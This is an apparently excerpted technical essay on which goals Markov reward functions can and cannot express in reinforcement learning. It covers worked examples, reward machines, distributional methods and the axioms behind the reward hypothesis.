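A Markov reward can depend only on the current state and action. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) gives the classic example of a goal that such a reward cannot express. The goal resembles the logical operation "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two statements is true.

Suppose an agent starts in room A and switches between rooms A and B at every step, whatever it does. Each room has a red and a blue button, and the agent presses one of them on each visit. The goal is to press different colors in the two rooms. There are four policies that depend only on the room: RB (red in A, blue in B), BR, RR and BB. Only RB and BR achieve the goal.

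With geometric discounting, the visits to room A have a total weight of $w_A=\frac{1}{1-\gamma^2}$ and the visits to room B have a total weight of $w_B=\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma^2}$. For any Markov reward $R$, the four values are

$$\begin{aligned}
V(RB)&=w_AR(A,\text{red})+w_BR(B,\text{blue}),\\
V(BR)&=w_AR(A,\text{blue})+w_BR(B,\text{red}),\\
V(RR)&=w_AR(A,\text{red})+w_BR(B,\text{red}),\\
V(BB)&=w_AR(A,\text{blue})+w_BR(B,\text{blue}).
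\end{aligned}$$

The good policies and the bad policies contain the same four terms, so

$$V(RB)+V(BR)=V(RR)+V(BB).$$

If each good policy had a higher value than each bad one, the left-hand side would be larger than the right-hand side. So no Markov reward can express the goal.

The sums are equal only because the buttons don't affect where the agent goes. Abel and colleagues give an argument that does not need this assumption. If RB and BR are both optimal, then both buttons are optimal in each room. Any policy that chooses an optimal action in every room is optimal, so RR and BB are optimal too.

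Their work also gives a way to rule out rewards that make one good policy better than the other. In an MDP, any suboptimal policy can be improved by changing its action in a single state. If BR were worse than RB, changing one of its buttons would have to improve it, but either change gives RR or BB, which are meant to be worse.

### Sets of acceptable policies

The button goal is an example of what Abel and colleagues call a set of acceptable policies. The designer divides the deterministic policies into good and bad ones. A reward function expresses the set if all the good policies have the optimal value from the starting state and every bad one has a lower value. In a weaker version, the good policies may differ in value as long as each has a higher value than every bad one.

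The goal "don't press blue in both rooms" shows the difference. RB, BR and RR are all acceptable. If they have the same value, then by the equation above BB must have that value too, so the stricter version is impossible. A reward of 1 for red and 0 for blue satisfies the weaker one.

Their main theorem says that for some environments and some sets of acceptable policies, no Markov reward expresses the set. The same holds for some rankings of policies and some rankings of finite sequences of states and actions. Another of their examples is "always move in the same direction" on a grid, where the acceptable policies are always going up, always going down, always going left and always going right. Letting the designer choose the discount factor or the transition probabilities does not always help, and neither helps in the button example.

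*The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) informally restates the theorem as if every finite environment had an inexpressible set. This is too strong, because in an environment with one state and two actions, a Markov reward can make either action best or both equally good, which covers every possible set.

Abel and colleagues also show how to find a suitable reward when one exists. A policy's value is the sum of the rewards for each state and action, weighted by how often the policy produces them, with later occurrences discounted. The requirement that one policy beat another is therefore a linear inequality in the unknown rewards. A linear program can find a reward, or show that none exists, in polynomial time, because it only has to compare the good policies with the bad ones that differ from them in a single action. If the designer may use only a fixed, finite set of reward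 values, the problem becomes NP-hard.

They drew 200 random sets at each setting, mostly in environments with four states and three actions, to see how common inexpressible sets are. In nearly every setting, some sets were inexpressible, and the share rose as the acceptable policies became less alike. Random sets may not resemble the tasks people want done, so a designer can't infer from these shares how often the problem will arise in practice.

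### Several objectives

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, require a reward to rank all policies correctly. They argue that an agent in a complex environment will rarely find the optimal policy, so the reward has to guide its choice among the others. Without this requirement the question is almost trivial, because a reward of 1 for every action that a chosen deterministic policy would take, and 0 for all others, makes that policy optimal.

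They first consider an agent with several rewards and a rule for trading them off. They prove that a single Markov reward can reproduce the rule's ranking of policies only if a weighted sum of the rewards does so too. This rules out, apart from degenerate cases:

- maximising the worst of several expected totals
- giving one reward absolute priority over another
- maximising the number of rewards that reach their thresholds
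- maximising one reward once another has reached a threshold.

Suppose an agent picks either an apple or a pear at every step, and we rank its policies by the smaller of the expected discounted totals of apples and pears. If it picks an apple with probability $p$ each time, the totals are $\frac{p}{1-\gamma}$ and $\frac{1-p}{1-\gamma}$, and the smaller one is largest at $p=\frac12$. With a single reward, the agent's value is a linear function of $p$, so no single reward can make $p=\frac12$ strictly better than both $p=0$ and $p=1$.

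Skalse and Abate's intuitive explanation of the result is that the best choice may depend on how much of each reward the agent already has. This fits an agent that maximises the *expected value of the smaller total*, but their rule maximises the smaller of the two expected totals. Under their rule, tossing a fair coin at every step is optimal in the fruit example and needs no memory.

Keeping the rewards separate avoids the problem. Miura (2023) proves in *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* that a Markov reward with several components can characterise any non-degenerate set of deterministic policies. In the button example, one component could count red presses and the other blue presses. The good policies are then those with a positive value in both components.

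### Attitudes to risk

Skalse and Abate next ask whether a Markov reward can make an agent cautious. They compare a certain reward of 5 with a 0.5 chance of 11. An agent that maximises its expected total reward takes the gamble, which is worth 5.5 on average. An agent that maximises the expected square root of its total prefers the certain 5, because $\sqrt5\approx2.24$ and $\frac12\sqrt{11}\approx1.66$.

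If it has already collected 100, however, it prefers the gamble, because the certain option is now worth $\sqrt{105}\approx10.25$ and the gamble is worth $\frac12\sqrt{111}+\frac12\sqrt{100}\approx10.27$. The best choice therefore depends on past rewards, which a Markov reward cannot take into account.

The argument from the button example makes this precise. Let $p$ and $q$ be two state-action pairs, with $q$ giving a reward larger by $d$. Compare the four sequences that begin $pp$, $pq$, $qp$ and $qq$ and then continue with $p$ forever. Under any Markov reward, $pp$ and $qq$ have the same combined return as $pq$ and $qp$. If the original return of $pp$ is $g$, the other three are $g+\gamma d$, $g+d$ and $g+d+\gamma d$. A new reward whose return is always $f$ of the original one would therefore need

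$$f(g)+f(g+d+\gamma d)=f(g+\gamma d)+f(g+d).$$

For a strictly concave $f$, such as the square root, the right-hand side is larger.

Skalse and Abate prove more generally that if $\gamma\ge0.5$ and two Markov rewards rank all possible sequences of states and actions the same way, then one reward's return is a positive multiple of the other's plus a constant. They leave open whether the condition on $\gamma$ is necessary.

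Some condition of this kind is needed. Suppose three actions have rewards of 0, 1 and 2 under one function and 0, 1 and 3 under another, and $\gamma=0.2$. All later rewards together can change the return by at most 0.75 times the smallest difference between two rewards at the current step. Both functions therefore rank sequences by the first step at which their rewards differ, so their rankings always agree. But multiplying by one constant and adding another cannot turn 0, 1 and 2 into 0, 1 and 3.

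The theorem covers all sequences, including those that a particular environment makes impossible. Skalse and Abate note that in a tree-shaped environment, where each state has only one possible past, a Markov reward can represent any transformation of the return. The designer would have to know the environment in detail to write such a reward, and it would stop working in a different environment.

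### Goals about what is possible

The goal "you should always be able to return to the start" is about what the agent can do, so the agent can satisfy it without ever returning. Skalse and Abate call such goals modal, and define a modal reward as one that depends on the state, the action and the environment's transition probabilities. They prove that in any one environment some Markov reward ranks policies the same way as the modal reward, but that no single Markov reward does so in all environments, unless the dependence on the transition probabilities makes no real difference.

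Suppose two buildings are identical except that a door locks behind the agent in one and stays open in the other. The agent should be penalized for walking through the door only in the first building. But the state and action are the same in both buildings, so a Markov reward must also be the same.

Giving the reward function memory doesn't solve this, because the history doesn't show whether the door locks until someone tries it. The utility function of Mennen's agent depends on the program that generates the world, so it could represent the goal, but only if the designer could specify what a locked door looks like in an arbitrary program.

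### Adding memory to the state

In the button example and the gamble, the state lacks a fact about the past. Adding that fact to the state makes the reward Markov. For the buttons, the state in room B only needs to include which button the agent pressed in room A. A reward of 1 for pressing the other colour in B, and 0 for everything else, then expresses the goal. An agent that swaps the two colours from one round to the next earns the same reward. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) likewise mentions a simple way to construct states that resolves the counterexample.

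When a reward's weight depends on its time step, the state has to track time. To give reward $r_t$ the weight $\gamma_t$ in a method that discounts by $\gamma^t$, we multiply the reward by $\gamma_t/\gamma^t$. The product is a Markov reward if the state includes $t$. When only even-numbered rewards count, with weights $\gamma^t$, the state only needs to include whether $t$ is odd or even.

For weights $\frac{1}{t(t+1)}$, the clock and the rescaled rewards both grow without limit. With $\gamma=0.95$, the rescaling factor is about 0.017 at step 100 and about $2\times10^{16}$ at step 1,000. This is the same obstacle as in the lamp example, where no fixed geometric discount decayed slowly enough.

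### A reward machine at work

Tasks with several stages need a record of which stage the agent has reached. In 2018, Rodrigo Toro Icarte and colleagues introduced reward machines to keep this record. A reward machine is a finite automaton with a few internal states. For each internal state and each event, such as entering a certain room, it specifies the next internal state and the reward.

Krug and Neider (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Symbolic Reward Machines*, use the example of a robot in an office. It has to visit room E, then room F, and then return to its starting point A, for rewards of 1, 2 and 10. The machine has four internal states:

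- **0:** waiting for E
- **1:** waiting for F
- **2:** waiting for A
- **3:** finished.

Suppose the robot visits F, E, A, F and A, in that order.

| Visit | Place | Machine state before | Machine state after | Reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | F | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | E | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | A | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | F | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 5 | A | 2 | 3 | 10 |

The robot gets a reward of 0 for its first visit to F and 2 for its second, so the reward depends on the machine state as well as the robot's position and move. An ordinary method can therefore treat each pair of position and machine state as a single state and solve the usual Bellman equation. Krug and Neider use this construction to prove that their learning method converges to an optimal policy.

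In their grid version, the office has 15 × 11 = 165 positions and the machine has four states, so there are 660 pairs. Toro Icarte and colleagues' learning method, QRM, uses each move to update the robot's estimates for all four machine states at once, so the robot does not have to learn about each pair separately. For example, the robot earned nothing when it first walked into F, but QRM can calculate from the machine's rules that it would have earned 2 in machine state 1.

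### Running totals

The cautious agent needs to remember how much reward it has collected. Without discounting, the matching Markov reward is easy to write down. If the agent values its final total $x$ at $f(x)$, the reward at each step is

$$f(\text{total after the step})-f(\text{total before the step}).$$

These differences add up to $f(\text{final total})-f(\text{starting total})$. If $f$ is the square root, three rewards of 1 in a row become 1, 0.41 and 0.32. For the goal "collect exactly three apples", with $f(x)=-|x-3|$, each of the first three apples gives a reward of 1 and every further apple gives a reward of $-1$.

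Ávila Pires, Rowland and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming*, develop a general method for goals of this kind. They add a running total, which they call the stock, to the state and update it after each reward by

$$c_{t+1}=\frac{c_t+r_{t+1}}{\gamma}.$$

Dividing by $\gamma$ expresses the total in terms of the current step. Suppose the agent's target is a discounted return of exactly 3, with $\gamma=0.9$. It starts with a stock of −3. After a reward of 1, its stock is $-2/0.9\approx-2.22$, so it now needs a discounted return of about 2.22 from the next step on. The target is part of the starting state, so one trained agent can pursue many targets. Ávila Pires and colleagues had a single agent achieve a range of specific scores in Pong.

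Their method estimates the whole probability distribution of future returns, because the average is not enough to evaluate $f$. It then chooses each action to maximise the expected value of $f(\text{stock}+\text{future return})$. They prove that it works under conditions that depend on $f$:

| Goal | $f(x)$ for stock plus return $x$ | Where their guarantee holds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| End as close as possible to a target | $-\lvert x\rvert$ | tasks of limited length, and endless discounted tasks |
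| Exceed a target | 1 if $x>0$, otherwise 0 | tasks of limited length |
| Exceed a target by a margin $b>0$ | 1 if $x>b$, otherwise 0 | tasks of limited length without discounting |

In an endless task, a method that evaluates one step at a time can fail when the goal is to exceed a target return, because that goal is not continuous. In one counterexample, the agent can take a reward of 1 and stop, or wait and receive no reward, and its goal is a return above 0. Taking the reward achieves the goal no matter how late the agent does it, so the method assigns the same value to waiting as to taking and can produce an agent that waits forever.

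A fixed margin fails because the stock is rescaled at every step. Rescaling preserves whether a return is above a target, but a margin of 1 at the start becomes $\gamma^{-t}$ after $t$ steps, and the agent cannot infer $t$ from the stock alone. Earlier work by Nicole Bäuerle and others recorded the discounted total and the factor $\gamma^t$ separately, which in effect keeps track of the time step. Ávila Pires and colleagues suggest that this may be why those methods don't need the same condition.

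### How much memory a goal needs

For given rewards, two pasts can share a memory value if they lead to the same rewards in every possible future. The smallest sufficient memory has one value for each group of pasts that are alike in this sense.

| Goal | What the agent has to remember | Number of values |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Collect reward on even-numbered steps only, with weights $\gamma^t$ | whether the step is odd or even | 2 |
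| Press different buttons in two rooms | the button pressed in room A | 2 |
| Visit E, F and A in order | the current stage | 4 |
| Collect exactly three apples | the number of apples so far, up to three | 4 |
| Maximise rewards with weights $\frac1{t(t+1)}$, using a fixed geometric discount | the number of steps so far | unlimited |

The apple counter can stop at three because every further apple carries the same penalty. The memory needed can also depend heavily on whether a task has a fixed order. Visiting ten rooms in a fixed order takes 11 memory values, but visiting them in any order takes $2^{10}=1024$, one for each set of rooms the agent may already have visited.

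When an agent has several independent goals, the number of memory values it needs is the product of the numbers needed for each goal. The office robot with the three-stage task, the apple counter and the odd-or-even clock would need 4 × 4 × 2 = 32 memory values, giving 5,280 combinations of memory and position. A planner has to compute a value for each combination, and a learner without a shortcut like QRM's needs experience of each. At the extreme, the agent remembers its whole history. Abel and colleagues give the resulting growth in the number of cases as one reason to study Markov rewards.

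### Where reward machines fall short

A standard reward machine reads events such as "entered room E", so someone has to write a function that turns the robot's coordinates into events. Krug and Neider regard this as the main practical obstacle, because most existing environments don't supply events. Their machines instead use rules that test the coordinates directly, such as whether the robot's position lies within a given range.

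They also present a version that learns the machine from experience, starting with a single-state machine. Whenever the machine predicts a different reward from the one the environment gives, the algorithm stores that run as a counterexample and builds a new machine that fits all the stored runs. The user still has to supply either the possible rules or templates for them.

Learning a machine this way becomes difficult when rewards are noisy. In *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines*, Corazza, Gavran and Neider (2025) describe a miner who has to find equipment, dig up ore and take it to market, where the price varies. If identical runs earn 0.95 one day and 1 the next, no ordinary reward machine fits both. If the runs differ in some irrelevant way, the algorithm may add states to explain the difference in price, and the machine keeps growing. (A shorter version of this work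 appeared in 2022, so the problem is not new.)

One solution is a machine whose transitions produce probability distributions instead of fixed rewards. Only the average of each distribution affects which policy is best, so the learning algorithm needs to learn only the averages. It requires a known limit on the size of the noise, and it assumes that the noise never makes two different averages indistinguishable. For example, it can't reliably distinguish rewards spread evenly between 0 and 1 from rewards spread evenly between 0.1 and 0.2, although their averages are 0.5 and 0.15.

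A machine built from a true-or-false condition may also give no reward until the agent completes the whole task, so the learner gets very little guidance. *Expressive Temporal Specifications for Reward Monitoring* (Adalat and Belardinelli, 2025) instead uses conditions that can hold to a degree between 0 and 1. For a robot with the goal "get close to the charger at some point", the monitor stores the greatest closeness so far in a register and gives that amount as the reward at each step. If the robot's closeness is 0.2, then 0.6, then 0.5, its rewards are 0.2, 0.6 and 0.6. In some of the paper's test environments, agents learned faster with these monitors than with true-or-false ones.

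They prove that the number of monitor states and transitions grows only linearly with the length of the goal's formula, and that a policy based on the enlarged state is good enough. But their enlarged state includes only the monitor's state and leaves out the numbers in its registers, which the reward depends on. Suppose the robot's final choice is between a certain closeness of 0.7 and an even chance of 1 or 0, and only the final payment counts. If its best so far is 0.2, the certain option gives 0.7 and the gamble averages 0.6. If its best so far is 0.9, the certain option gives 0.9 and the gamble averages 0.95. The best choice depends on the register, so the enlarged state has to include the register's contents, which can take far more values than the monitor has states.

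Some goals cannot be expressed as rewards, however much memory we add. *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) proves that temporal logic and long-run average reward can each express a ranking of policies that neither Markov rewards nor reward machines can. For example, suppose that pressing a button lights a lamp permanently, that the agent presses it with probability $p$ at each step, and that we care only whether the lamp ever lights. Every policy with $p>0$ eventually lights the lamp with probability 1, so these policies are all equally good and better than the policy with $p=0$.

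With discounted, bounded rewards, a tiny change in $p$ can change the agent's value only slightly, even if the rewards depend on the whole history. So if all policies with $p>0$ have the same value, the policy with $p=0$ must have that value too. Average reward can give $p=0$ a different value. For example, a reward of 1 at every step while the lamp is lit gives a long-run average of 1 for every $p>0$ and 0 for $p=0$.

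## The axioms behind discounted Markov reward

Examples like the two rooms show that Markov rewards can't express some goals. To determine which goals they can express, one can state axioms, which are conditions on an agent's preferences, and prove that a discounted Markov reward represents the preferences exactly when the axioms hold.

Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis is that we can think of any goal or purpose as maximising the expected sum of a single number that the agent receives, its reward. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Michael Bowling and colleagues work out for which preferences this is true.

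### What expected utility gives

Bowling and colleagues start with preferences over lotteries, where a lottery assigns a probability to each possible finite history. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theory of expected utility has four axioms:

- **Completeness:** given any two lotteries, the agent prefers one of them or is indifferent.
- **Transitivity:** if $A$ is at least as good as $B$ and $B$ is at least as good as $C$, then $A$ is at least as good as $C$.
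- **Independence:** mixing $A$ and $B$ with the same chance of $C$ does not affect which is better.
- **Continuity:** if $B$ ranks between $A$ and $C$, some mixture of $A$ and $C$ is exactly as good as $B$.

Preferences satisfy these axioms if and only if there is a utility function $u$ such that the agent ranks lotteries by expected utility. The function is unique up to adding a constant and multiplying by a positive number. Since the outcomes here are histories, $u$ is a history utility, but it is defined only on finite histories.

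The four axioms give $u$ no structure over time, so a Markov reward needs another axiom. *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh, 2022) notes that each history counts as a separate item, so an agent may need its whole past to decide what to do next. If a reward may depend on the whole history, the reward hypothesis is trivially true for such preferences, because each step's reward can be the change in utility at that step.

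### Temporal γ-indifference

Let $x$ be a transition, meaning one observation and the action the agent takes in response. Let $x\cdot A$ be the lottery $A$ with $x$ added at the start of every history. The fifth axiom, temporal γ-indifference, requires that for each $x$ there is a number $\gamma(x)$ between 0 and 1 such that, for all lotteries $A$ and $B$,

$$\frac{1}{1+\gamma(x)}(x\cdot A)+\frac{\gamma(x)}{1+\gamma(x)}B\ \sim\ \frac{1}{1+\gamma(x)}(x\cdot B)+\frac{\gamma(x)}{1+\gamma(x)}A,$$

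where $\sim$ means that the agent is indifferent.

If $\gamma(x)=1$, a fair coin decides between $A$ and $B$, and the agent doesn't care which of the two has to wait until after $x$. If $\gamma(x)=\frac12$, the one that waits has probability 2/3 and the other has probability 1/3. These odds compensate for the fact that $x$ halves the importance of whatever follows it. In terms of utility, the axiom is equivalent to

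$$u(x\cdot A)-u(x\cdot B)=\gamma(x)\,[u(A)-u(B)].$$

The main theorem of *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* is that preferences satisfy all five axioms if and only if there are a reward $r(x)$ and a discount $\gamma(x)$ such that

$$u(x\cdot h)=r(x)+\gamma(x)\,u(h)$$

for every history $h$, with a utility of 0 for the empty history. The proof is short. Taking $A$ to be $h$ and $B$ to be the empty history in the previous equation gives $u(x\cdot h)-u(x)=\gamma(x)u(h)$, so we can set $r(x)=u(x)$. Conversely, if the recursion holds, subtracting it for two different histories gives the axiom back.

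Two numbers per transition, a reward and a discount, now determine the utility of every history. We can find them from the utilities of short histories. If one cup of tea has utility 2 and two in a row have utility 3.8, then $3.8=2+2\gamma$, so the discount $\gamma$ for a cup of tea is 0.9.

The discount may depend on the transition because the axiom does not relate the discounts of different transitions. Suppose a history has utility 1 if the agent has lit a lamp and 0 otherwise. Lighting the lamp has reward 1 and discount 0, because nothing afterwards changes the utility. Every other transition has reward 0 and discount 1. To get the usual constant discount, we have to require the same $\gamma$ for every transition.

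### Memorylessness

Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh use a simpler axiom, memorylessness, under which $A$ is at least as good as $B$ if and only if $x\cdot A$ is at least as good as $x\cdot B$. Together with the first four axioms, it leads to the same recursion. Since $u(A)$ and $u(x\cdot A)$ rank all lotteries in the same way, $u(x\cdot A)$ must equal a positive multiple $\gamma(x)$ of $u(A)$ plus a constant $r(x)$. The multiple $\gamma(x)$ can now be greater than 1.

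*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* states that memorylessness is equivalent to the fifth axiom if $\gamma(x)$ may be any non-negative number. Strictly, $\gamma(x)$ must be positive. After lighting the lamp, the agent is indifferent between all continuations, and memorylessness would require it to have been indifferent between them before lighting it too. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) fixes this by letting each event either preserve the agent's ranking or make it indifferent to everything that follows.

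### Two valuations that fail the test

The agent that maximises the expected value of its worst payout satisfies the first four axioms, because it maximises an expected utility. To test the fifth, let $x$ be a first payout of 1 and compare possible second payouts.

| Second payouts compared | Difference in utility on their own | Difference after a payout of 1 | Discount this requires |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
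| 2 and 1 | 2 − 1 = 1 | 1 − 1 = 0 | 0 |
| 1 and 0 | 1 − 0 = 1 | 1 − 0 = 1 | 1 |

No single $\gamma(x)$ fits both rows. For example, with $\gamma(x)=\frac12$ and the payouts in the first row, the left-hand lottery in the axiom is worth $\frac23\times1+\frac13\times1=1$ and the right-hand one is worth $\frac23\times1+\frac13\times2=\frac43$.

Memorylessness fails too, since this agent prefers the bold button for a single press but the steady one after a payout of 1. The agent still keeps to its plans, so an agent can violate the fifth axiom and be consistent over time.

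Many ordinary discount vectors also fail. With weights $\frac{1}{t(t+1)}$, a reward of 0.4 now is worth 0.2 and a reward of 1 at the next step is worth about 0.17. If an unrewarded step comes first, the same rewards are worth about 0.07 and 0.08, so the ranking reverses. Adding a clock to the observation fixes this, because a transition at step $t$ can then have the discount $\frac{t}{t+2}$. The rewards stay between 0 and 1, whereas a fixed geometric discount would require rescaling them by enormous factors.

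### Earlier derivations by Koopmans, Epstein and Pitis

Economists had used similar axioms long before. In *Stationary Ordinal Utility and Impatience*, Koopmans (1960) considered infinite consumption programs without uncertainty. Under his stationarity axiom, if two programs start with the same consumption, removing that first period and moving the rest one period earlier must not change which program is better. He showed that stationarity, with continuity and a few other simple postulates, implies impatience for broad classes of programs.

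Epstein (1983), in *Stationary Cardinal Utility and Optimal Growth under Uncertainty*, extended these ideas to lotteries. He assumed that putting one particular level of consumption first doesn't affect how the agent ranks what follows, and that the choice of level makes no difference. Together these assumptions amount to memorylessness. The resulting utility is

$$U(c_0,c_1,c_2,\dots)=v(c_0)+B(c_0)\,U(c_1,c_2,\dots),$$

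where $B$ is always below 1 but may depend on consumption. Epstein needed a further axiom to make $B$ constant: preferences over risks in the first two periods must not depend on consumption after them.

Pitis (2019), in *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning*, brought this approach to reinforcement learning. His agent has preferences over pairs of a starting state and a policy. He assumes these preferences do not depend on the time or on the history before that state. His dynamic consistency axiom requires the agent to rank its later plans the same way just before and just after an action. The result is a reward $R(s,a)$ and a discount $\Gamma(s,a)$ that both depend on the state and action.

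In Pitis's main example, an agent walks along a cliff forever on one of three parallel paths. It can jump down a level but can't climb back up. Staying on the low path forever is worth 100, the middle path 0 and the high path 50. Suppose the other plans have the values shown here:

| Plan | Agent's utility | Best fit with a fixed $\gamma=0.9$ |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Start in the middle and jump down immediately | 80 | 80 |
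| Start in the middle and jump after one more step | 70 | 70 |
| Stay in the middle forever | 0 | −20 |
| Start high and jump down twice immediately | 70 | 70 |
| Start high, take one more step and then jump twice | 60 | 60 |
| Stay high forever | 50 | −30 |

To fit the second row, a step along the middle path needs a reward of $70-0.9\times80=-2$, and receiving −2 forever is worth −20. The same calculation for the high path gives −3 per step and a total of −30. With the fixed discount, the middle path therefore ranks above the high one, as it does for other values of $\gamma$ below 1. All the values fit if each path has its own discount, with a reward of 25 and a discount of 1/2 for a step on the high path, and a reward of 0 and a discount of 7/8 for a step on the middle path.

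The fixed discount gives the best plans their correct values. Pitis proves that this is always possible for any $\gamma$ below 1, so the errors affect only suboptimal plans. These errors matter if the agent never finds the best plan, which is also why Skalse and Abate wanted rewards to rank all policies correctly.

Pitis allows some discounts above 1, as long as distant outcomes eventually stop mattering. Epstein's framework allows none. With a discount of 1.1, putting the same step in front of two programs 100 times would multiply the difference in their utility by almost 14,000, which is impossible if utility is bounded. Pitis replies that an agent needs no preferences about impossible sequences, such as repeating the same opening move in one chess game.

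### Should preferences ignore the past?

Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh argue for memorylessness by first assuming that the current state contains everything relevant to predicting the future. They find it reasonable that the state should also contain everything needed to compare possible futures. But information can matter to the agent even if it is useless for prediction. For example, an agent that maximises its worst payout has reason to care what its first payout was, even if that doesn't help it predict later ones.

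A better defence is that we can choose what counts as the state. Pitis constructs states by grouping histories that end in the same environment state and leave the agent with the same preferences over policies. His assumption then holds automatically, although there may be infinitely many groups even if the environment has only a few states. Similarly, *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* lets a designer base rewards on observations the agent doesn't have, such as the internal state of a reward machine.

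This defence makes the axiom a much weaker claim about goals, because any expected-utility preference can satisfy it if the state may include the whole history. The axiom then mainly helps the designer check whether a particular state description leaves out something that matters.

Another option is to drop the axiom and still work recursively, as *History-Dependent Recursive Preferences in Markov Decision Processes* (2026) does with preferences that may depend on the full history. One of its axioms requires the decision maker to agree with their future self after the next state is known. The functions that combine present and future value then depend on the history too.

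### Are all outcomes comparable?

Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024), in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, question the completeness axiom. Drawing on the philosopher Ruth Chang, they suggest that some pairs may not be comparable, such as happiness and justice, or even a walk on the beach and breakfast.

Calling two options equally good is a stronger claim than calling them incomparable, even though the agent must choose in either case. If a walk and a breakfast are equally good, adding one cent to the breakfast makes it better. Someone who finds them incomparable may still have no preference after the extra cent. A reward function can't represent incomparability, but neither can any single utility function over histories, including Wyeth and Hutter's, so this objection gives no reason to prefer those to Markov rewards. Abel and colleagues recommend keeping reward as one language for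 goals while remaining open to others.

Continuity is also disputed. Suppose a designer considers a fatal accident so bad that no benefit could justify even a tiny increase in its probability. Then no mixture of the accident and a good outcome is exactly as good as a slightly less good outcome, which violates continuity. Shakerinava and colleagues show that without continuity, utilities become lists of numbers, and the agent compares later numbers only if the earlier ones are equal. The recursion still holds, with a list of rewards for each event and a matrix in place of the discount.

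Independence excludes goals with a constraint on averages. Suppose a delivery company wants the most profit it can get while keeping its expected safety score at 0 or above:

| Option | Profit | Safety score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rushed job | 3 | −1 |
| Ordinary job | 1 | 0 |
| Training day | 0 | 2 |

The company prefers the ordinary job to the rushed one because the rushed job breaks the constraint. Now suppose a coin toss will decide between a job and a training day. Planning the rushed job gives an average profit of 1.5 and an average safety score of 0.5, which meets the constraint, so the company prefers it to the ordinary job, which gives an average profit of 0.5. If the coin then lands on "job", the company must either abandon its plan or take a rushed job that is acceptable only because the coin could have landed on the training day. Bowling and colleagues argue that what an agent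 should do after a given history shouldn't depend on what could have happened instead.

Their treatment of risk needs a correction, because an agent that maximises its average total reward minus a penalty for variance violates independence as well as the fifth axiom. They say that it violates the fifth axiom and that a larger state solves the problem, but a larger state can't fix the violation of independence. With a penalty of 4 times the variance, the agent prefers a certain 1 to a certain 0. If each is mixed with a half chance of 0, the first is worth $0.5-4\times0.25=-0.5$ and the second is still worth 0, so the preference reverses. A larger state can help an agent that maximises the expected square root of its total reward, because that agent violates only the fifth axiom.

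Many people violate independence too. Bowling and colleagues reply that a stated goal is different from a person's behaviour in pursuing it. Whether an agent violates the axiom also depends on which lotteries the axiom covers. *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* (2026) considers agents that get a bonus for randomising their own actions. Such an agent can prefer tossing a coin between two equally good actions to taking either one, which violates independence if the agent's own coin tosses count as lotteries. The paper applies the axiom only to chance events in the environment and combines it with Pitis's recursion.

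### Ranking policies by their eventual outcomes

The axioms concern finite histories, but a policy can run forever. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* connects the two by assuming that one policy is at least as good as another if, at every length from some point on, the agent finds the histories produced by the first policy at least as good as those produced by the second. Abel and Ho call this view natural but say it is only one possible choice.

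Under this rule, some policies cannot be ranked against each other. Suppose there is no discounting, and one policy earns 1, 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0 and so on, while another earns 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1 and so on. Their totals keep overtaking each other, so neither policy stays ahead for good. Completeness therefore fails for policies, although it holds here for lotteries over histories.

The rule can also make distinctions that a designer doesn't want. Suppose two agents press the lamp's button with probabilities 0.5 and 0.1 at each step. After ten steps, the lamp is lit with probability 0.999 for the first agent and 0.65 for the second. The first agent stays ahead at every later step, so the rule ranks it higher, although both agents are certain to light the lamp eventually. A designer who cares only whether the lamp ever lights would have to compare the limits of these probabilities instead. Pitis's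 axioms exclude that goal, because they require the value of following a policy for $n$ steps and then switching to approach the value of never switching as $n$ grows. Under that goal, waiting $n$ steps and then lighting the lamp is worth 1 for every $n$, so its value doesn't approach 0, the value of waiting forever.

However, the rule counts reward wasted early on, which average reward ignores. With a constant discount below 1 and bounded rewards, the choice of rule matters much less, because the totals converge and any policy with a higher limit is eventually ahead.

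### Which object is Markov

Wyeth and Hutter cite the five-axiom theorem and remark that results of this kind typically rely on Markov assumptions that don't apply to their setting. Abel and Ho, by contrast, stress that it covers partially observable environments and policies that depend on the whole history. The two descriptions are compatible because they concern different parts of the model:

| Object | What it may depend on in the theorem |
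| --- | --- |
| Environment's next observation | the whole history |
| Policy's next action | the whole history |
| Reward $r(x)$ | the latest observation and action |
| Discount $\gamma(x)$ | the latest observation and action |
| Ranking of possible continuations | not the past, unless the latest transition makes the agent indifferent to all of them |

Only the reward and discount have to be Markov, and the restriction on preferences makes that possible. Pitis's results, and those of Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh, do assume an environment with Markov states, so Wyeth and Hutter's remark fits them more closely.

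Standard AIXI with a constant geometric discount satisfies the fifth axiom, no matter how complicated its environment is. Its reward is part of the percept, so $r$ can return the reward from the latest percept, even if the environment needs memory to calculate it. Wyeth and Hutter's more general utilities can violate the axiom even in a memoryless environment, as with the agent that maximises its worst payout. The theorem also uses probabilities that add up to 1, so it does not determine how to value a hypothesis that stops predicting.
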